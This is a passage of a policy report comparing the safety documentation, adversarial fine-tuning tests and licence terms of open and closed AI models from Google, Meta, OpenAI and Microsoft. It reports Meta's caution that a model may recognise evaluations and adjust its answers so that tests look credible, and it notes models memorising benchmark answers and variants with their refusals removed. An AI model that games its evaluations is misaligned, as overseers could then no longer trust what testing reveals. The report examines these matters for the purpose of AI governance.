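The next table compares the contents of the documents. "None known" means the developer doesn't appear to have published any. The entries for Muse Spark Open cover only the launch announcement, since Meta put the detailed results in the model card. For Microsoft's closed line, the table uses MAI-Image-1, the image generator the company has documented most fully.

| Model | Dangerous abilities with published tests | Safeguards on and off | Adversarial fine-tuning | Outsiders named | Example of a limit admitted |
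|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (open) | Biology and chemistry; hacking; AI self-improvement | Results with refusals and after removing them | Yes | METR, SecureBio, Daniel Kang | Weaker than o4-mini at following the host's instructions over the user's |
| GPT-5 (closed) | Same three | Tests of the model and of its filters | None known | METR; US and UK government institutes | No definitive evidence for its "High" biology rating |
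| Gemma 4 (open) | None | Without filters only | None known | None | General warnings about bias, misuse and privacy |
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | Weapons; hacking; manipulation; AI research; undermining control | One verdict on abilities | None known | Outsiders tested it, but Google doesn't name them | Some tests used a slightly earlier version |
| Muse Glimmer (open) | Chemistry and biology | One rating; everyday uses tested with filters | None known | None | Tests can't cover every scenario |
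| Muse Spark Open (open) | Not itemised | Not separated | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Muse Spark (closed) | Chemistry and biology; hacking; loss of control | Weapons risk rated before and after safeguards | None known | Apollo Research, Irregular | Weak against persistent jailbreaks |
| Phi-4 (open) | None known | Refusals compared with earlier Phi models | None known | None known | Guessed personal traits from voices before a fix |
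| MAI-Image-1 (closed) | None known | Tested before and after adding filters | None known | None known | Strict filter blocks some harmless pictures of children |

The table does not show how thoroughly each model was tested. Every entry in the second column for Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark covers several tests, while the gpt-oss entry for AI self-improvement covers a few tests run without extra training.

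### Google's two lines

The gap is widest at Google. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* contains about 600 words on responsibility and safety, of which about 110 describe the tests and their results. It has seven tables of performance scores but no safety figures. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google published both a model card and a separate report on severe dangers, and Google DeepMind says the card contains more essential information than its earlier ones. Google's documents on its closed models have therefore become more detailed, while those on Gemma no longer include results from weapons and hacking tests.

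Google's policy largely explains this. For its frontier models, Google directs readers of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page to safety reports for full evaluation results and to model cards for summaries. It doesn't seem to have written a safety report for any Gemma 4 model, presumably because it doesn't consider them frontier models. Google also says it upheld the Frontier Safety Framework for Gemma 4, but this is hard to check because it doesn't say which version it applied, and it had revised the framework as recently as 17 April 2026.

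In the technical report, Google also says it remains committed to "monitoring downstream model usage", but it gives no details. Google can't see what people type into downloaded copies, so this may mean counting downloads, following public variants or reading outside research. Each would be useful, but they are very different from monitoring a hosted service.

Google's safety results for Gemma 4 may not cover the version without instruction training, which is easy to miss on the download pages. Google DeepMind's *gemma-4-31B* page offers only that version but has the same model card as the instruction-trained model, including the claim of "minimal policy violations". Google labels the performance scores there as results for the instruction-trained models but doesn't label the safety results this way.

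### Meta's three documents

Meta's report on the closed Muse Spark opens with two summary tables with 47 rows of results, most of which include scores for rival models. Meta's card for Muse Glimmer, which Unsloth's *Muse-Glimmer-30B* page reproduces, gives results on eight safety-related tests, six of them in biology and chemistry. The launch announcement for Muse Spark Open gives no safety test results, although that model is far more capable than Glimmer.

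The Muse Spark report is also the most useful of the three for judging an open release, because Meta marks which results come from the model and which from the deployed product. The refusal scores for weapons, severe hacking requests and manipulation of people come from the product. Most of the others come from the model without Meta's filters. A reader can therefore estimate which protections would remain if the model were downloaded. The Muse Spark Open announcement doesn't allow this estimate, because it mentions "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" without separating model results from product results.

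Meta also acknowledges the limits of its tests in the Muse Spark report. It says that the model may recognise some evaluations, and that observing behaviour can't rule out that a model capable of sophisticated strategy could in principle adjust its answers to make a whole set of tests look credible. It also warns that two rival models seem to have memorised winning answers to one of its benchmarks. Admissions like these can count against a company, so they make the rest of the report easier to trust.

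Glimmer's card is short partly because Meta refers readers to the Muse Spark report for its methods. Avoiding 20 pages of repetition is reasonable, but it doesn't make up for Glimmer's missing bottleneck scores.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's publications on gpt-oss and GPT-5 differ more in subject than in quantity. OpenAI calls the gpt-oss card a model card rather than a system card because many other organisations will build systems around the models and make their own safety decisions. The gpt-oss documents describe a model under attack, while the GPT-5 card describes a model together with the protections around it. Each includes information the other lacks. The GPT-5 card doesn't describe what the model could do after hostile retraining, though this matters less because outsiders don't have its weights.

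OpenAI also published the reasoning behind its test, arguing that a developer assessing an open release should test a reasonable range of the ways a malicious user could change the model, including fine-tuning. Readers can judge the card by that standard, which applies equally to Gemma 4 and Muse Spark Open. OpenAI had to keep the retrained models private, so outsiders can check its result only by retraining gpt-oss themselves.

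The Microsoft pair is a weak comparison, because a text model and an image generator can do different kinds of harm. But for both models, Microsoft describes a fault and how it fixed the fault, which is more than Google does for Gemma 4.

### Why length doesn't measure effort

Meta's document on Muse Spark is long only partly because the model has more safeguards to describe, which is the usual explanation for long documents on closed models. The contents list allows a rough count of the pages Meta gave to each topic.

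| Subject in the Muse Spark report | Pages, roughly |
|---|---:|
| Summary, governance and methods | 11 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 19 |
| Hacking | 15 |
| Loss of control | 22 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks and other attacks | 23 |
| Model behaviour, including personality and values | 44 |
| Content safety | 10 |
| Appendices | 11 |

In the 158-page report, only about six of the 19 pages on chemical and biological risks deal with mitigations. The largest part, at 44 pages, covers topics such as flattery, honesty, the model's personality and how it ranks other models in conversation. Almost all of this could apply to an open model too, so the need to describe safeguards can't explain most of the difference in length between the report and Glimmer's card. It is a better explanation for Gemini 4 Argon, because parts of Google's 217-page report cover monitoring, account enforcement and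 access for trusted users, which a downloaded model doesn't have.

The amount of work behind each page also varies widely. Google's manipulation study of Gemini 3 Pro needed 610 people, and its result fits in a sentence. An automated benchmark that runs overnight can fill several pages with scores. The gpt-oss card includes long tables of ability in 14 languages and at three levels of reasoning effort, which add length but no safety work. A developer that wanted to look careful could lengthen its report with little work.

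Much more can become public about an open model than its model card contains, because anyone can run the tests that the developer left out. Google published no biology scores for Gemma 4, but Meta published some when it compared the model with Glimmer. Hossain and colleagues ran tampering tests on 21 open models, and few of those models' developers had published such evidence.

Outsiders find it much harder to measure the abilities of closed models, as Meta discovered while writing its own report. Meta left Claude Opus 4.6 out of its comparison of biological and chemical abilities because the model refused too many questions. For one test of manipulating people into giving up information, it compared Muse Spark only with open models because the closed ones it could access refused too often. Refusals are good for safety, but they also prevent rivals and academics from measuring the underlying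 ability. The public then depends on the developer's own document or on testers the developer gives access to. Irregular, which had such access to Muse Spark, published its own account and, like Meta, found that the model couldn't complete attacks from start to finish.

This partly justifies a shorter document for an open model. But outsiders can't tell from the weights which training texts the developer removed, what result would have stopped the release, or whether staff found a problem and released the model anyway. Nobody is responsible for running the missing tests, either. Google's Gemma gets attention because it is popular, but a less popular model might get none. Running Muse Spark Open takes about a terabyte of memory, so few academic groups will retrain it to see what it can do.

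### What independent scorecards rate

The main scorecards grade whole companies, so they can't show whether a company's open models get less attention than its closed ones. In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, whose indicators on testing and risk governance were described earlier, the highest grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, Meta, Alibaba and two other Chinese developers were all in the D range. Google's C covers both Gemini and Gemma, although the documents on the two differ enormously.

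Developers known for open models did badly in that edition, but this is weak evidence about openness itself. xAI, which keeps its current models closed, scored about the same as Meta. Much of the index concerns governance, such as whether a company has a framework and how it treats internal critics. A company could improve its grade on those points without changing how it tests its open models.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure, covering training data, computing power, risks and effects on users. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025.

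| Company | Score out of 100, December 2025 |
|---|---:|
| IBM | 95 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| xAI | 14 |

IBM, which isn't one of the seven developers but also releases open-weight models, scored highest. Mistral and Alibaba also release capable open models but scored near the bottom, so releasing a model's weights doesn't mean a company publishes much about it. The index concentrates on each company's flagship, so a thin Gemma card or a thorough gpt-oss study would barely affect its developer's score. The index didn't include Microsoft. Both scorecards predate Gemma 4 and the Muse family, so Meta's long reports of 2026 would probably raise its score on disclosure.

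Individual models can be rated, as capability trackers already do. Epoch AI ranks 240 open and closed models on a single scale and puts Gemini 3 Pro 55th. The closest safety equivalents, Hossain and colleagues' tampering tests and Casper and colleagues' review of ten technical reports, cover only open models. A customer choosing between Gemma and Gemini can look up which is more capable, but has to read Google's own documents to compare their safety.

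## Do licences and usage policies take the place of safety work?

Differences in licence terms don't explain the differences in testing. OpenAI ran the most demanding published test of any open model covered here and attached a usage policy of two sentences, which fits a trade-off between writing rules and doing safety work. But Google dropped its long list of banned uses with Gemma 4 and has published no tests of that model's weapons or hacking ability. Google and OpenAI now ask very little of people who download their models, while clauses that protect a developer's revenue have spread. Neither usage rules nor revenue clauses seem to have stopped anyone determined to misuse a downloaded model, though both can influence companies that want to stay within the law.

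### How the terms bind someone who has the file

Copyright normally stops people from copying a work without permission. A licence gives that permission on certain conditions, and anyone who breaks them can lose it. An acceptable-use policy is a list of forbidden uses that the developer makes part of the licence. Courts haven't settled whether copyright protects model weights, which are numbers that a computer produced, so developers also write their terms as contracts. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), people accept the terms by clicking a button, or by using or distributing the model.

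Apache 2.0, a standard licence for open-source software, lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the work if they keep the licence text and notices and mark the files they changed. It bans no uses, and a developer can't revoke the permission even if it dislikes what someone does with the model. The MIT licence, which Microsoft uses for Phi-4, is shorter and about as permissive.

### What each developer forbids

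Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* still cover the Gemma models released before Gemma 4. Anyone who passes on one of these models must include Google's restrictions in their agreement with the next user. The restrictions also cover a new model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma.

Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* forbids uses including malware, phishing, harassment, sexual chatbots, automated decisions about things like jobs or insurance, and attempts to get around safety filters. It doesn't mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, so only the general bans on crime, violence and dangerous activities would cover them.

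Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) prohibits military, nuclear and espionage uses, activities covered by American laws on biological and chemical weapons, and any attempt to remove safety measures. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* also prohibits military uses, but it does not refer to those two weapons laws or prohibit removing safety measures. Meta therefore added restrictions for the model family that it released without a published risk assessment.

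OpenAI's *Usage Policy* for gpt-oss requires only that the user obey applicable law. Its one other sentence is about the company's aims.

Google chose the Apache 2.0 licence for Gemma 4 after feedback from developers, whom Google DeepMind said it wanted to support "without restrictive barriers". According to a reply in *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, anyone who uses Gemma 4 through Google's programming interface must follow Google's prohibited-use policy, but someone who downloads the weights does not have to. The *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bans, among other things, content that facilitates violent extremism, self-harm or illegal activity, and Google can close the account of a customer who breaks it.

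| Model | Licence | Banned uses | Main commercial condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma before version 4 | Google's own | Long list, which users must pass on | None |
| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence | None |
| Llama 4 | Meta's own | Long list, including military use | Separate licence above 700 million monthly users |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 and a usage policy | Unlawful use | None |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 and a usage policy | Left to the usage policy | None |
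| Muse Spark Open | Muse Model License | Not covered in Meta's announcement | Separate agreement for hosts above $20 million a year |
| Phi-4 | MIT | None | None |
| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | None | None |
| Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 | None | None |
| Devstral 2 (Mistral) | Modified MIT | None known | No rights above a monthly revenue limit |
| Grok 2 | xAI's own | Those in xAI's usage policy | No training of rival general models |

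Baseten, a company that hosts models, covers the usage policy for Muse Glimmer in its account of Meta's licences. The policy's legal force is uncertain because Apache 2.0 already lets users use the model without the policy's limits.

### Clauses that protect the business

Under the Llama 4 licence, any company that had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release must ask Meta for permission, which Meta can refuse for any reason. Meta introduced the same limit with Llama 2, and Fortune (2023) observed that it seemed to shut out competitors in social media, such as Snapchat with its 750 million users. The limit would make little sense as a safety measure, since a company of that size is much easier to hold to account than an anonymous downloader.

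Meta's licence for Llama 2 banned people from using the model or its outputs to improve other language models. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) has no such ban, and instead requires anyone who distributes a model improved with Llama to begin its name with "Llama". The naming rule advertises Meta, but it also has a small safety benefit, because if a Llama model turns out to have a fault, outsiders can find the honestly labelled models derived from it.

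The Muse Model License continues the commercial approach, with what Meta describes as "limited commercial terms". Financial Express interprets the $20 million threshold as a way to stop cloud companies from profiting from Meta's research without paying, and contrasts it with DeepSeek's permissive licences. Developers may still distil smaller models from Muse Spark Open.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used the $20 million figure before Meta did. Its licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, requires a business that hosts models for others to sign an agreement with Moonshot if the business and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months (Willison 2026). Mistral had attached a revenue limit to its programming model Devstral 2 in 2025, in a licence that Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, calls "janky".

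Some clauses fit neither category. Meta's Llama 4 policy doesn't license the family's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people who live in the EU or companies based there, though Europeans may use products that others build with these models. This restriction doesn't prevent harmful use and probably reflects Meta's dispute with European regulators. A policy's length is therefore a poor measure of how much it has to do with safety.

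### Who could enforce the terms

Only the developer, or someone further down the chain of agreements, can normally enforce these terms. A person cheated by a scammer who used Llama has no claim under Meta's licence. Google names the courts of Santa Clara County, California, for disputes over the earlier Gemma models, and Meta names the California courts for Llama.

If Google or Meta ends the agreement over a violation, the user must delete every copy of the model. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". It could do this if the model runs on Google's cloud, but not if it runs on an offline laptop.

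To enforce a ban, the developer has to learn of the misuse, identify the person responsible, show that they used its model, and reach them through a court. Meta asks the public to report violations by email, which suggests that it can see little misuse itself. If, for illustration, each step succeeded half the time, only one misuser in 16 would face any consequence, and half seems too high for the first step. Even a successful lawsuit wouldn't retrieve copies of the model that the person had passed on.

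Some breaches are easy to see because many of the uncensored models on Hugging Face carry the name of the model they came from. Those made from Llama 4 or from Gemma models before Gemma 4 probably break the terms, which forbid getting around safety measures. The licences for gpt-oss and Gemma 4 don't forbid removing refusals. None of the seven developers seems to have publicly sued anyone, or ended anyone's licence, over a banned use of its open weights.

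In March 2023, after someone leaked the weights of the first LLaMA, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice asking it to remove a tool for downloading them, according to GitHub's public archive of such notices. Copies of the weights continued to circulate.

Developers have a much better enforcement record on their hosted models, where Microsoft, for example, sued the group that resold access to its services.

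### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known apparent breach of an open model's use policy concerns Llama 2. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research body, had built a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT from the 13-billion-parameter version. They fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 military dialogue records and described the work in a public paper. The paper didn't make clear whether anyone had put the tool into service.

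Meta responded that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy. It also made a marginal-risk argument, that one outdated American model hardly mattered given how much China was investing in AI.

Meta could prove this breach unusually easily, because the researchers had published their names and the model they used. It still had no realistic remedy, since a Californian court can't do much to a Chinese military institute. Days later Meta announced an exception to its ban on military use, allowing American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. The policy therefore mainly let Meta choose which armed forces had its permission, and had no visible effect on the Chinese military.

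Meta has since become more welcoming to Chinese users in general. Wang welcomes developers in China who adopt Muse Spark Open. That welcome doesn't extend to the army, but having many users in China makes a ban on military use harder to enforce.

### Do stricter terms go with less testing?

There is a plausible case that policies replace safety work. Lawyers can write a policy in a few days and reuse most of it for the next model, whereas adversarial fine-tuning is expensive. Policies also move responsibility to users. Google makes users "solely responsible" for what the earlier Gemma models produce, and Llama 4 users must cover Meta's costs if a third party makes a claim over their use of the model.

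If developers used licences and usage policies in place of safety work, models with more banned uses should get less testing. The table compares the two, counting only terms aimed at preventing harm.

| Model | Terms against harmful use | Published tests of dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Long list | Weapons, hacking, persuasion, self-copying |
| Gemma 3 | Long list | One set of weapons questions |
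| Llama 4 | Longest list | No framework assessment |
| Grok 2 | xAI's usage policy | None |
| gpt-oss | Obey the law | Three dangers, with adversarial fine-tuning for two |
| Muse Glimmer | A usage policy | Chemistry and biology; other ratings inferred |
| Gemma 4 | None in the licence | None |

Across the whole table, models with lighter terms tend to have had slightly more testing, as the substitution argument predicts. But most of that pattern comes from gpt-oss, and seven models from four companies are too few to support much of a conclusion. The companies also differ in ways unrelated to licences.

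Changes within one company are more informative. Google loosened its terms between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, and its published testing shrank. Meta did the same between Llama 4 and Glimmer, and its published testing grew, but in the meantime the company had also acquired new AI leadership and faced new legal duties. Muse Spark Open doesn't support the argument either, because Meta gave it extra safety training even though its commercial terms are stricter than Glimmer's.

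This is a weak test, because a developer that worries about a model might both test it more and write stricter terms, which would hide any substitution between the two. The table does rule out a simple pattern in which one replaces the other.

Developers also don't need a list of banned uses to avoid most liability, because Apache 2.0 provides the model "as is" and excludes most of it. Google therefore kept most of its legal protection when it moved Gemma 4 to Apache 2.0, and gave up only the bans. If the purpose of its use policy was to shield the company with little effort, Google lost little by dropping it and gained users who disliked the old terms.

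There is also some evidence that policies and safety training go together. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that the risks Meta targeted in Llama 2's safety training correspond closely to the uses its licence forbids. Anthropic similarly used its policy to define which prompts Claude 3 was wrong to refuse. In both cases the developer used one list of harms for the user's obligations and the model's behaviour, so writing the policy may have helped the developer plan the training.

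OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse requests under its own safety policies but requires only that users act lawfully. Its retraining study is more relevant because the licence allows people to remove those refusals. A retraining study of Gemma 4 would matter for the same reason.

### What the terms can do

The usual reply is that licences are meant to deter lawful companies and give the developer grounds for legal action, not to stop criminals. This is partly right, depending on what the terms forbid.

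A licence that bans fraud or terrorism adds little, because people willing to risk prison will also risk breaching a contract. A ban on something lawful but risky can matter more. The Llama 4 policy forbids users to operate critical infrastructure or heavy machinery with the model, and requires them to tell their own customers about known dangers. An electricity company might be legally free to connect a language model to its control systems, but its lawyers would probably stop it from using Llama 4 for this. Under the earlier Gemma terms, they would also have stopped it from letting the model decide alone whom to hire. Gemma 4's licence contains neither restriction, so Google dropped the part of its policy most likely to have had an effect. Nobody seems to have measured how many such projects the terms prevented.

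The terms also create problems for honest users. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, a post to a mailing list about open-source licences, Duan (2025) asks whether someone who cleans a dataset with Moonshot's Kimi and then trains a model on it has "used" Kimi for that model, and how to count monthly users when the licence lets people sublicense it. He calls the growing number of modified licences a "quagmire of legal noncompliance". Such doubts may lead careful companies to avoid a model that careless ones use anyway. This is a good reason to prefer a standard licence, and it is consistent with Google's explanation for its change.

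A clear ban in a licence lets a developer act against misuse without having to prove a crime. The developer can ask a site to take down a variant of the model or a hosting company to drop a customer, and both are more likely to comply than someone who downloaded the model anonymously. Developers have this option with Llama 4 and the earlier Gemma models, but there are few known cases of them using it. With an Apache-licensed model, they would have to rely on the site's own rules or on ordinary law.

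The clause requiring large hosts of Muse Spark Open to sign an agreement with Meta may have the most potential for safety, though Meta probably wrote it for commercial reasons. Hosts are the companies best placed to run filters and notice abuse. Meta could require them to do both and end the agreement if they didn't, but it hasn't announced any such condition. The condition wouldn't cover smaller hosts or anyone who runs the model privately, but it would restore some of the server-side protection that Muse Spark loses when Meta publishes the weights.
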